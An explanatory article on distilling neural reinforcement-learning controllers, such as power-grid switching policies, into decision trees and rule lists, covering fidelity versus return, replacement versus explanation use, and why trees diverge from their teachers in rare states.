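# Fidelity Gaps Between Distilled Control Policies and Their Neural Teachers

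## Neural controllers and the trees distilled from them

Policy distillation turns a neural network trained to control a system into a simpler model that people can read. An engineer records what the network, called the teacher, does in many situations and fits a small model, called the distilled policy, to the record. The distilled policy is usually a decision tree, but sometimes a list of rules or a short program. Researchers have distilled controllers for elevators, simulated cars and power grids. The distilled policy rarely matches the teacher exactly, and the two may differ in situations that are uncommon but very important.

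### A controller for a power grid

A transmission line can carry only so much power before it overheats, sags or damages the equipment around it. Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by paying power stations to change their output or by switching to reroute the power. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes two kinds of switching that cost almost nothing. One is connecting or disconnecting a line, and the other is "bus splitting", which regroups the connections inside a substation so that one electrical node becomes two. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) attributes the low cost to the use of existing circuit breakers, many of which withstand tens of thousands of operations. However, operators cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. When a line opens, its flow spreads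 over the remaining lines according to the laws of physics, so a switch that relieves one overload can cause another.

Reinforcement learning is a way to train a controller for such a job by trial and error, normally in a simulator. Grid researchers often use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE that advances in steps of five minutes. At each step the controller receives the *state*, a list of numbers such as the loading of every line, the output of every generator and which lines are in service. It then picks an *action*, for instance "reconnect line B" or "do nothing". The *policy* is the rule that leads from states to actions. After each action the simulator returns a *reward*, a number that might be positive while all lines stay within their limits and sharply negative after a blackout. The *return* is the total reward over a run, with later rewards usually discounted:

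$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hundred steps ahead (a little over eight hours on the grid) counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Such a controller works in *closed loop*, meaning that its action at one step helps determine the state at the next. A different switching action at noon changes the line loadings at 12:05 and may, by evening, put the grid in a state the other choice would never have produced. A program that labels photographs does not have this problem, because a wrong label does not affect the next photograph.

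### What a tree offers that a network does not

In a neural controller, the policy consists of layers of arithmetic units joined by numerical weights. An engineer can print out every weight and still learn little about the policy. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, attributed this to the hundreds or thousands of parameters in typical networks and to the fact that the effect of one input often depends on the values of the others. Examining the units one at a time doesn't work either, because a concept that means something to an expert often corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units. Even for the easy task of getting a simulated car up a hill, where the state consists of only position and velocity, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 1,419 parameters in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement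 Learning*. The stakes are higher for a power grid operator. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) notes that an unexplained command may set off cascading failures or be hard to justify afterward.

A decision tree reaches its action through a chain of explicit tests. Here is an invented one for a small grid, with four leaves (the end points that hold the actions):

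```
Loading of line A at most 90% of its limit?
├── yes: do nothing
└── no:  Line B in service?
         ├── no:  reconnect line B
         └── yes: Loading of line A at most 93%?
                  ├── yes: do nothing
                  └── no:  split the busbars at substation 5
```

When line A is at 95% and line B is in service, the tree's path ends at the busbar split, and the tests along that path are the complete reason for that action. An engineer can dispute that reason, for example by objecting that none of them checks line C, which will have to carry the diverted power.

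### Distillation step by step

In the basic procedure, the engineer first lets the teacher network control the simulator and records each state with the action the network chose. Nobody has to label the data, and collecting more takes only computing time. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes a dataset of 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes (complete runs), with 50 numbers for each state. Dahlin and colleagues ran their hill-climbing network for 1,500 episodes and then balanced the data so that the three possible actions appeared equally often, which left 167,085 pairs.

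Suppose the record for the small grid holds 10,000 states, about five weeks of operation. The teacher did nothing in 9,900 of them, split the busbars at substation 5 in 70, and reconnected line B in 30.

The next step is to fit a tree. Ideally this means finding, among all trees $T$ up to some chosen depth, the one with the fewest mismatches, that is, the smallest value of

$$M(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[T(x_i) \neq a_i]$$

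Here $N$ is the number of recorded states, $x_i$ is one of them and $a_i$ is the teacher's action there. $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the states in which the tree's action differs from the teacher's. Searching all possible trees is infeasible for most problems, so engineers tend to use CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a method from 1984 that builds a tree one split at a time.

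CART begins with all the states in one group. For each measurement and each candidate threshold, it works out how mixed the teacher's actions would be in the two groups that the threshold creates. The usual measure of mixture is the Gini impurity,

$$I = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of states in the group that carry action $k$. A group with a single action has impurity zero. The 10,000 grid states start at 0.0198. A threshold of 90% on the loading of line A puts 9,880 states on one side, all of them "do nothing", and 120 on the other: 20 "do nothing", 70 busbar splits and 30 reconnections. Those 120 are very mixed, with an impurity of 0.569, but they make up only 1.2% of the record, so the weighted average drops to 0.0068. If no other measurement and threshold does better, CART keeps the split and starts again inside each group. Among the 120, the test on line B isolates the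 30 reconnections, and a second threshold on line A separates the remaining 20 from the 70. CART never goes back to revise an earlier split, so the finished tree may not be the best one of its size.

Then comes pruning. Without a limit, CART keeps splitting until its groups are pure, and the lowest splits may reflect accidents of the record. Large trees also defeat the purpose. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 internal nodes each at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. Any single decision still takes at most 15 or 20 tests, but hardly anyone will read such a tree from end to end. CART's own pruning method sets a price $\alpha$ on each leaf and keeps the version of the tree with the lowest total

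$$R(T) + \alpha\,|T|$$

where $R(T)$ is the share of recorded states in which tree and teacher differ and $|T|$ is the number of leaves. The four-leaf grid tree has $R = 0$. Cut down to a single leaf, "do nothing", it has $R = 0.01$, and once $\alpha$ rises above 0.005 that single leaf is the cheapest tree on offer. An engineer can also watch the reward while pruning. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) pairs every pruning step with a measurement of performance, which makes visible what each simplification costs.

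Last, the engineer compares tree and teacher on held-out states, meaning states that played no part in the fitting.

### Fidelity and the fidelity gap

Fidelity is how closely the distilled policy's outputs match the teacher's over a stated set of states. Its commonest measure is the agreement rate, the share of tested states in which both choose the same action:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}} \mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}(x) = \pi(x)]$$

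with $\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}$ for the held-out states, $\hat{\pi}$ for the tree and $\pi$ for the teacher. The fidelity gap is a fuller notion. It is the set of states in which the two policies differ, together with how often those states occur and what the difference costs. Two trees can have the same agreement rate and very different gaps.

On a fresh set of 10,000 states in the same proportions, the one-leaf grid tree agrees with the teacher in 9,900, an agreement rate of 99%. The other 100 are the states in which the teacher acted to relieve the grid, and the tree is wrong about all of them. In general, if emergencies make up a share $p$ of the tested states, a tree can miss every one and still score $1 - p$, which is 99.9% when one state in a thousand is an emergency.

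Large distilled trees can score well on test data and still perform poorly as controllers. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, describes an experiment with CART trees fitted to car-driving policies. The largest trees had an accuracy above 99.9% on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

A gap can be fairly harmless even when the agreement rate is modest. Craven extracted a tree from a network that controlled elevator cars in a simulated ten-story building by choosing whether each car should stop or continue. The tree had only four internal nodes, and it agreed with the network in 89% to 92% of states, depending on the traffic. The two disagreed mostly in states where the network estimated that both actions would turn out about equally well, and almost never where it rated one action clearly better.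 This suggests that the disagreements did little harm, provided the network's estimates were accurate.

When a controller outputs a quantity, such as a force, fidelity can be measured by how close the tree's output is to the teacher's. Closeness on recorded states may not show how the tree behaves when it controls the system. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher balances a pole on a moving cart with finely graded force, while the tree has one fixed force per leaf. The tree's forces closely tracked the teacher's on identical recorded states. In closed loop, however, the tree switched rapidly between force levels, and the pole swung between two boundaries without falling. On a real machine, this switching could cause wear that the teacher would not.

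How much a fidelity gap matters depends on how the tree is used. In *replacement use*, the tree controls the system and engineers discard the network after training. In *explanation use*, the network still controls the system and people read the tree to understand the network's behavior.

### From rule extraction to policy extraction

The idea is older than deep learning. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces it to the late 1980s, when S. I. Gallant built expert systems around neural networks and wrote a routine that extracted if-then rules from a simple network. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Their classification separates methods that analyse a network's individual units from methods that use only its inputs and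 outputs, with a mixed category between them. They also proposed judging extracted rules by their fidelity to the network, accuracy on the underlying task, consistency across training sessions, and comprehensibility. Fidelity and accuracy can conflict, as Zhou later argued.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, took the sealed-box route with an algorithm called TREPAN. An ordinary tree-fitting method runs short of data as it goes down, because each split divides the examples that remain. TREPAN makes up the shortage by generating artificial inputs and running them through the network, so that in their experiments at least 1,000 examples stood behind every split. To choose which node to expand next, it ranks them by

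$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where $\text{reach}(n)$ is the estimated fraction of examples that arrive at node $n$ and $\text{fidelity}(n)$ is the estimated agreement with the network among them. The rule is sensible if the aim is a high agreement rate. It also means that a node which few examples reach gets a low priority, even if tree and network disagree about everything there. On four classification tasks, among them heart-disease diagnosis and the voting records of members of Congress, the trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test examples.

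Craven's elevator tree also came from TREPAN, so the extraction of control policies goes back at least to 1996, although his thesis dealt mainly with classifiers. Modern work on control dates from about 2018, after deep reinforcement learning had begun to produce strong neural controllers. That year Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama presented VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER uses CART to extract trees from such controllers. They wanted trees more for verifying safety than for readability, because existing tools could check a tree efficiently, while checking a large network was slow or infeasible.

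## Replacing the network or explaining it

Whether a disagreement between the tree and its teacher counts as an error depends on how the tree is used. If the tree replaces the network, it makes an error when it picks an action with a lower expected return than another action available in that state, whatever the teacher's choice. If the tree explains the network, any action that differs from the teacher's is an error, even if it is better.

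### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou drew this distinction in 2004, prompted by the question of which settings users should choose for a rule-extraction algorithm he had published with colleagues a year earlier. The algorithm could extract rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy or, under other settings, with moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The usual criteria, those of Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, did not settle the choice because they called for both high fidelity and high accuracy.

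His argument concerns classifiers, where every input $x$ has a correct answer $h(x)$. With $f_N(x)$ for the network's answer and $f_R(x)$ for the answer of the extracted rules,

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)]$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq h(x)]$$

Now add to the test set an example $t$ that the network gets wrong. If the rules give the network's answer on $t$, their accuracy drops. If they give the correct answer, their fidelity drops. The size of the conflict follows from this. Suppose the network errs on a share $e$ of the examples. On each of those, the rules can match the network or the correct answer but never both, so

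$$\text{fidelity} + \text{accuracy} \leq 2 - e$$

If the network's error rate $e$ is 3%, rules that copy it perfectly are 97% accurate, and perfectly accurate rules have 97% fidelity. No set of rules can avoid this conflict between fidelity and accuracy unless the network is perfect, and Bewley remarks that people would have much less reason to explain a network they knew to be perfect. A small set of rules also makes its own mistakes, and whoever fits it has to decide which examples it should get right.

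Zhou's solution was to separate two goals. Rule extraction *using* neural networks uses the network as a tool to produce an accurate model that people can read, so the result should not be judged on fidelity. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims at understanding how a trained network works, and accuracy should not be a criterion. He even considered it undesirable for such rules to be more accurate than the network, because they could not show how the network actually works. The first goal corresponds to replacement use and the second to explanation use.

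A later experiment on medical insurance costs shows how far accuracy can fall while fidelity stays high. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network that explained 87% of the variance in the costs. A linear model fitted to the network's outputs explained 92% of the variance in those outputs, but only 67% of the variance in the costs themselves. Another linear model, fitted directly to the costs, explained 78%, so it was the better choice for anyone who wanted a simple predictor.

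### Agents have no correct answers

A controller has no $h(x)$. Nobody can look up the correct switching action for a grid at 12:05, because its merit depends on what happens over the following hours. Bewley therefore replaced accuracy with the expected return of the tree when it is in control:

$$\bar{V}_{\hat{\pi}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat{\pi}}}\left[V_{\hat{\pi}}(s)\right]$$

Here $V_{\hat{\pi}}(s)$ is the tree's expected return from state $s$ onward, and $d_{\hat{\pi}}$ is its visitation distribution, meaning how often each state occurs while the tree is in control. A tree that matches its teacher's return may still have low fidelity, because two policies can reach the same return in very different ways. For example, one grid controller might relieve line A by splitting busbars, and another by reconnecting line B an hour earlier.

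A tree's measured fidelity depends on which states the engineer counts. $F_d$ is the rate at which the tree and teacher agree over states drawn from a distribution $d$, which can be the teacher's, the tree's, or one over selected states of interest, such as those that strongly affect the return. These measures can give different scores for the same tree because, in closed loop, each disagreement sends the two policies toward different states. A perfect copy would score 100% on every measure and earn the same return as the teacher. Small trees are seldom perfect copies, and Bewley warns that improving one measure need not improve the others.

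Bewley objects that researchers often fit a policy to one measure and then report another. In one of his examples, Coppens and colleagues fitted a tree to the actions of a network that played a Mario game, but judged the tree by its reward. The reward leveled off about 30% below the network's, and going from six levels to seven doubled the size of the tree for no gain. In another, Nageshrao and colleagues compared a car-following controller with the rules extracted from it by how similar their actions looked over time. The two cars would have drifted into different situations, so this did not compare how they responded to the same situation. Bewley includes one of his own papers among the examples, and he also questions whether a proof about a tree carries over to its network.

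An engineer who plans to replace the network may well train a policy for fidelity because that is a convenient target, then use return as the final test. The claim that nobody should judge such a policy by its return is therefore a little too strong. The reported return is misleading when the reader takes it as evidence that the tree explains the network.

### When the teacher is wrong

In the small grid described earlier, splitting the busbars at substation 5 relieves line A and pushes the power onto line C. Suppose that in one state out of 10,000, line A is at 95% and line C is almost full. The teacher splits the busbars anyway, line C overloads, and the grid blacks out. Doing nothing would have been safe. Suppose also that a tree matches the teacher in the other 9,999 states but does nothing in this one.

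The disagreement is a gain if the tree replaces the network, because the tree avoids a blackout, but it hides a defect if the tree is used to explain the network. An operator who reads the tree will conclude that the controller leaves the grid alone when line C is nearly full, and will have no reason to watch for times when it doesn't. For this reason, Bewley calls it "an actively bad result" when an explanatory model outperforms the network.

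In the reverse case, the teacher network does nothing and the tree splits the busbars. If the tree has replaced the network, it causes a blackout that the network would have avoided. If the tree only explains the network, it causes no blackout directly, but it points operators to a defect that the network does not have. They might override a sound controller or spend weeks repairing it.

| Teacher's action | Tree's action | Tree replaces the network | Tree explains the network |
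|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | avoids a failure | hides a defect |
| right | wrong | adds a failure | suggests a defect that isn't there |
| wrong | the same wrong action | inherits the failure | shows the defect |

The agreement rate is 99.99% in the first two rows and 100% in the third. In the third row, an engineer who reads the tree can notice that no test checks line C and then retrain the network.

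A tree meant to explain the teacher should copy its mistakes, perhaps more carefully than anything else, while a replacement should leave them out, provided the engineer can tell which actions are mistakes. Identifying mistakes takes evidence about return, because disagreement between the tree and the teacher does not show which policy is right.

In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) studied a small task in which an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. The task has only 16,944 reachable states, so he could compute returns exactly. He distilled networks into short programs, which are ordered lists of logical rules, and compared each program's actions with its teacher's most probable actions. With well-trained teachers, the programs disagreed in about 5% of states, weighted by how often the teacher visits them. In all fifteen training runs, switching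 to the teacher's action in any of those states would never have raised the program's return. The programs therefore lost nothing as replacements, but as explanations they would have been wrong about the teacher's action 5% of the time. Where the errors affected the return, they would have made the teacher look better than it was.

Garrido-Merchán added another step for teachers whose training he had cut short. An algorithm proposed edits to the program and kept only those that raised the exact return. The typical return rose from 0.60 to 0.81, the best possible, while the disagreement rate rose from 29.2% to 31.5%. He describes the result as "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone". Something similar may have happened on the power grid, where Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that their trees could beat a half-trained teacher partly because the teacher still chose at random among actions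 it rated about equally.

### Scores that come apart

The same pattern appears to a much smaller degree in Atari games. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, distilled networks that played Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. SILVER estimates how much each input contributed to the network's choice, looks for states on the border between two actions, and fits a simple model to those states. One distilled policy agreed with its Ms. Pac-Man teacher in 82.9% of states but played poorly, while another agreed with its Road Runner teacher in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the teacher.

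The contrast is striking but weak evidence. The two policies come from different games and training algorithms, and one is a tree while the other is a logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs and picks the highest. The method also fitted its models to very few states, one for each pair of actions, which gives 36 in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 in Road Runner.

A follow-up study allows a fairer comparison. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, used every state that the teacher visited in 1,000 episodes. For Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they distilled two policies from the same network:

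| Distilled policy | Agreement with the network | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree has higher fidelity, but the regression earns a much higher return. The teacher here was one of the weaker networks, which left plenty of room for improvement. With a stronger Lunar Lander network as teacher, the regression kept 99.1% of the teacher's return and the tree kept 81.8%.

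Qian and colleagues concluded that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is right when the tree will replace the network, but they also present the method as a way to understand networks and build trust in them. In both studies, the researchers picked a Ms. Pac-Man tree partly because it had outperformed its network, then asked volunteers (30 in the first study and 50 in the second) to work out what the tree would do. The answers can show whether people are able to follow the tree, but not whether following it helps them predict the network. A tree picked partly for beating the network is also an odd choice for testing that.

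In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) found that medium-sized trees avoided crashes better than the largest ones when driving simulated cars. They simulated eleven vehicles on five tracks, fitted a tree to 125,000 recorded decisions about acceleration, and pruned it in stages. Then they let trees from several stages drive, and counted collisions and traffic jams over 100 episodes. They were not sure why the medium-sized trees failed less often, but guessed that a tree with fewer leaves changes the acceleration less often, so the cars move more smoothly.

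Their result calls for caution because the teachers were two hand-coded controllers, not trained networks. One was a decision tree with 39 leaves, which another tree could in principle copy exactly. Failures were also rare. Across most pruning stages, the trees averaged one or two failures for one controller and three or four for the other, so a twofold difference between tree sizes may reflect only a few crashes.

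If a replacement is judged by its return, an engineer could also skip imitation and optimize the readable policy directly. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017) compared the two approaches in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, with industrial systems such as gas turbines in mind. They wanted controllers written as short equations, which genetic programming produces by recombining and mutating a population of formulas over many generations and keeping the best. The imitation version selected formulas whose actions were closest to those of a trained network. The direct version did not use the network and selected for the highest return on a learned model of the system.

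On the hill-climbing car, the two versions performed about equally well. On balancing a pole, direct optimization did better at almost every level of complexity. Imitation failed completely on the third test, the "industrial benchmark", a simulator with noise, delayed effects and three continuous controls, whose policies receive 180 numbers as input. Once the directly optimized equations reached a modest size, they outperformed even the network, which was about four thousand times as complex by the same measure.

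Hein and colleagues think the network had learned to exploit inaccuracies in the learned model, while the short equations were too restricted to do so. If so, an equation that imitated the network faithfully would have copied the exploitation. However, their imitation data came only from the network's runs. A method that also recorded the network's actions in the states the equations reached might have performed better.

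### Is there a halfway point?

Zhou and Bewley both hold that there is no coherent compromise between replacing the network and explaining it. In their view, someone who wants to replace the network should optimize return and ignore fidelity. Bewley adds, citing Cynthia Rudin, that eliminating the network may be the entire aim when decisions are high-stakes. Someone who wants to explain the network, they argue, should optimize fidelity and never consider deploying the tree.

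One reply is that fidelity often raises return. A tree that always matches its teacher must earn the same return, and Garrido-Merchán proves that the loss of return cannot exceed a limit proportional to the disagreement rate. In his well-trained case, though, the limit was more than ten thousand times the actual difference. More evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another, often larger, network. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that fidelity and accuracy go together when the student is far less accurate than the teacher, but that a student with the same design as its teacher can do better by not matching it. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong link between fidelity and improvement when training data were scarce. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that the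 link was weak in language models and negative on two sets of arithmetic problems.

Bewley could accept all of this, since he allows using the network as a stepping stone, particularly early in training. Fidelity to the network is then a means to a higher return, and the engineer can stop pursuing it once it no longer helps.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) concentrates the imitation on decisions that matter for return. It identifies them using the advantage of an action, which is how much better or worse the action's expected return is than that of what a policy would otherwise do. This makes sense whether the tree will explain the network or replace it, because a small tree cannot match its teacher everywhere. It doesn't resolve the case of line C, where the decision matters enormously and the teacher gets it wrong. If the advantages come from the teacher's own mistaken estimates,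 the fitting procedure will give extra weight to copying the mistake, which is useful if the tree is meant to explain the teacher but dangerous if it will replace the teacher.

Return can also be informative when the network stays in service. *ORCAID* (2026) treats a distilled policy that achieves a higher return than its network as a test result, because it exposes a weakness in the network. This seems right, and it suggests that the tree's performance is relevant to understanding the network. But the engineer finds the weakness by comparing the two policies, so someone who sees only the tree will miss it. A list of the states in which the policies differ, with the outcome of each action, would remove much of the risk that the tree makes the network look better than it is.

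The most serious objection, and I think the only one that bears on the claim itself, would be a case where a replacement's fidelity to its neural teacher is valuable for reasons other than training.

Suppose a network has run a real grid for two years under its operators' supervision. The engineer measures a new tree's return in a simulator, which is never quite accurate, with a reward that may omit things the operators care about. A tree that departs from the network and scores higher may be better, or it may be exploiting a flaw in the simulator, as the networks of Hein and colleagues apparently did with their learned model. The two years of safe operation are evidence for the tree only where it acts as the network did.

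An engineer in this position can reasonably look for the tree with the highest return among those that stay close to the network:

$$\max_{\hat{\pi}} \; \bar{V}_{\hat{\pi}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_d \geq 1 - \delta$$

With $\delta = 0$ the tree has to copy the network in every state that $d$ covers, and with $\delta = 1$ it is free to do anything. A value in between allows a limited number of departures, which people can review one at a time. This compromise is coherent, so the claim is too strong when the tree is meant to replace a teacher with a good record. The claim still holds when the tree is meant to explain the network. A higher return may reveal a weakness in the network, but it never makes the tree a more accurate description of what the network does.

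## Why trees depart from their teachers in rare states

Even when the goal is an exact copy, a tree distilled from a neural network usually matches it in ordinary states but differs from it in some rare ones. This has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Too few examples

Suppose a new record from the small grid contains 10,000 states. The teacher did nothing in 9,980 of them and split the busbars at substation 5 in the other 20, which were all emergencies. The engineer fits a tree with CART and requires at least 50 recorded states in every leaf, so that no rule is based on only a few chance cases.

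The 20 emergencies are too few to fill a leaf, so any leaf that contains any of them must also contain at least 30 ordinary states. A leaf takes the action of the majority of its states, which here is "do nothing". Every tree that meets the requirement therefore does nothing in all 10,000 states. It agrees with the teacher in 99.8% of states overall but in none of the emergencies.

A lower minimum makes an emergency leaf possible, but CART may still not create one if the engineer also limits the size of the tree. CART is greedy, meaning that it always takes the split that reduces impurity most at that moment. Splitting off a group that makes up a share $p$ of the record, when everything else has a single action, lowers the Gini impurity by

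$$2p(1-p)$$

For the emergencies, $p$ is 0.002 and the gain is about 0.004. If the teacher had also reconnected line B in 200 routine states, isolating those would gain about 0.039, almost ten times as much. The tree would split off the routine states first, and would split off the emergencies only if the size limit allowed another split.

Pruning can then remove splits that CART did find, because it counts the states a split corrects without weighing what happens in them. Suppose the tree isolates the emergencies with two tests, one on line A and one on line C. The tests add two leaves and correct 20 states in 10,000, a gain of 0.001 per leaf. Pruning cuts the branch as soon as the penalty $\alpha$ per leaf exceeds 0.001, whereas a single test that corrects the 200 routine states survives until $\alpha$ exceeds 0.02.

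*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* describes a different method, which removes the nodes the tree uses least during control. Some rarely used nodes turned out to be crucial to the reward, so the method reruns the tree after each cut and rejects the cut if the average reward falls too far. This check protects an emergency branch only if emergencies occur in the test runs and removing the branch noticeably lowers the average. On a version of Lunar Lander, the pruned trees' average rewards ranged from about 137 to 237, with a spread across runs of 91 to 164 points. With that much variation, a few extra crashes could easily go unnoticed.

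The engineer could also enter each emergency in the record ten times, which gives 200 entries, enough for them to get a leaf. But the copies add no information about the teacher's threshold. If line A was at 97% in the mildest emergency and never above 91% in an ordinary state, the teacher could switch anywhere between those values, and CART will put its threshold at the midpoint, 94%. Narrowing the range requires querying the teacher on more states.

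### Slanted boundaries

Suppose the teacher splits the busbars whenever the loadings of lines A and C add up to more than 170%. On a chart with one loading on each axis, the boundary between its two actions is a slanted line. An ordinary tree compares one measurement at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate this line with a staircase of horizontal and vertical segments. The two policies disagree in the small triangles between the stairs and the line.

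Garrido-Merchán worked out what finer stairs cost. He divides each of $d$ measurements into $B$ bins that hold equal numbers of the teacher's states, and considers lists of rules whose thresholds lie on the edges of the bins. For the best such list, the disagreement rate $\epsilon_B$ satisfies

$$\epsilon_B \leq \frac{K}{B}$$

where $K$ depends on the size of the teacher's boundary and on how densely states occur near it. So the disagreement can be made as small as the engineer likes. However, a slanted boundary crosses a number of grid cells that grows in proportion to $B^{d-1}$, and he concludes that the number of rules must grow at least that fast.

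The two-dimensional case is easy to check. Let both measurements run from 0 to 1, with states spread evenly over the square and a boundary from corner to corner. The boundary crosses $B$ of the $B^2$ cells and cuts each in half. A rule has to give the whole cell one action, so it is wrong in half of it, and the total disagreement is

$$B \times \frac{1}{2B^2} = \frac{1}{2B}$$

Ten bins give a staircase of ten steps and 5% disagreement, and reducing that to 1% takes fifty steps. Halving the disagreement takes twice as many bins, and the number of rules grows more steeply when there are more measurements. It roughly doubles in two dimensions and grows about fourfold in three, eightfold in four and 128-fold in eight. In Garrido-Merchán's simulations in two, three and four dimensions, the number of crossed cells grew as $B$ to the power 1.000, 2.011 and 2.909, close to the predicted 1, 2 and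 3.

For a controller with fifty inputs, the bound is less discouraging than it looks. If the boundary does not depend on a measurement, one rule can span a whole row of cells, so $d$ should count only the measurements across which the boundary slants.

The steps are coarsest in rare states. With ten bins, the top bin for line A holds the highest 10% of recorded loadings, which might run from 88% to 130%, so no rule can separate a loading of 90% from one of 125%. If the 20 emergencies are the states with the highest loadings, a threshold falls among them only when there are more than 500 bins ($B > 500$). CART chooses its own thresholds but can place them only between recorded values, which are far apart in emergencies.

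In Garrido-Merchán's experiments, rule lists using eight bins agreed with their teachers in more than 95% of states on two tasks, balancing a pole (four measurements) and swinging up a two-link arm (six). On Lunar Lander, which has eight measurements, agreement leveled off near 78% even with twelve bins and about 300 rules. Lunar Lander may also be harder for reasons other than its number of measurements.

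Better inputs can remove the problem. If the engineer gives the tree the sum of the two loadings as an extra measurement, a single test reproduces the teacher's boundary exactly. Features designed for the task raised fidelity by 19.7 percentage points in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. But the engineer has to know which combinations matter. An "oblique" tree finds them itself by testing weighted sums of measurements, but Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, point out that such tests are harder for people to read than a simple threshold. Oblique tests also make the tree harder to encode for a verification program.

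### States outside the record

A leaf gives the same output for every state that reaches it, however far that state lies from the leaf's training examples. Suppose a controller relieves line A by ordering a power station to reduce its output, and the teacher orders larger cuts for larger overloads. In the worst overload on record, the line reached 105% and the teacher ordered a cut of 20 megawatts. If a storm pushes the line to 130%, the network might order a cut of 80 megawatts, while the tree still orders about 20. The network had no training examples at 130% either, so 80 may be wrong. Even so, a tree used to explain the network would mispredict the network's output, and a tree used to replace it may fail to relieve the line.

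Deproost and colleagues replace the constant leaves with linear functions. Their method divides the states into regions, each made up of the states nearest a central point, and fits a linear function to the teacher's actions in each region. It then adds regions where the teacher's value estimate for the linear function's action is low. A linear function continues its slope beyond the data, which is often closer to what a network does than a constant is. However, a low estimate doesn't always mean a bad imitation, because in some states every action turns out badly. The data also come entirely from the teacher's own runs, as before.

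The choice of inputs has a large effect here as well. Garrido-Merchán tested it with DoorKey, another key-and-door task, which comes in square grids of different sizes. He trained fifteen networks on an 8 × 8 grid, distilled trees from each on that grid alone, and ran the trees on other sizes without refitting. Some trees received absolute coordinates, such as the agent's column number. The others received relations, such as whether the agent faces the door. In each pair below, the first number is for a plain CART tree and the second for a VIPER tree:

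| Policy | Return on 8 × 8 | Return on 6 × 6 | Return on 16 × 16 | Median leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.978 | |
| Trees over relations | 0.968, 0.969 | 0.948, 0.947 | 0.968, 0.979 | 17, 14 |
| Trees over coordinates | 0.612, 0.505 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 359, 387 |

The teachers and the fitting methods were the same, so the inputs account for the collapse. A test such as "agent's column at least 5" refers to a different part of the room when the grid size changes, whereas "facing the door" means the same thing at any size.

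The relations included a hand-written search for the shortest path to the key, the door or the goal, which left a rule or tree little to decide except where to go next. The coordinate trees already performed well below the network on the grid they came from, so they were not good copies even there. A new grid size is also a much bigger change than a rare state in a familiar grid. Still, the result shows that a tree can imitate its teacher in new states if someone already knows what stays the same there.

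More varied training data can also help. Bewley and colleagues fitted one driving tree to data from the smallest of their five tracks and another to data from the largest. The tree fitted to the largest track did well on the other tracks, but the tree fitted to the smallest did badly, presumably because that track produced too few arrangements of vehicles.

### Contradictory labels

Many networks trained by reinforcement learning output a probability for each action and then sample an action from those probabilities. Suppose that in one emergency state the teacher splits the busbars 60% of the time and does nothing 40% of the time. Repeated visits to this state produce records with different actions, and a tree that always chooses the same action there can match at most 60% of them in the long run.

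The tree is more likely to learn the wrong action when a state is rare. If the record contains 101 visits to the state, the less likely action has only about a 2% chance of being chosen in most of them. With three visits, the chance is 35%.

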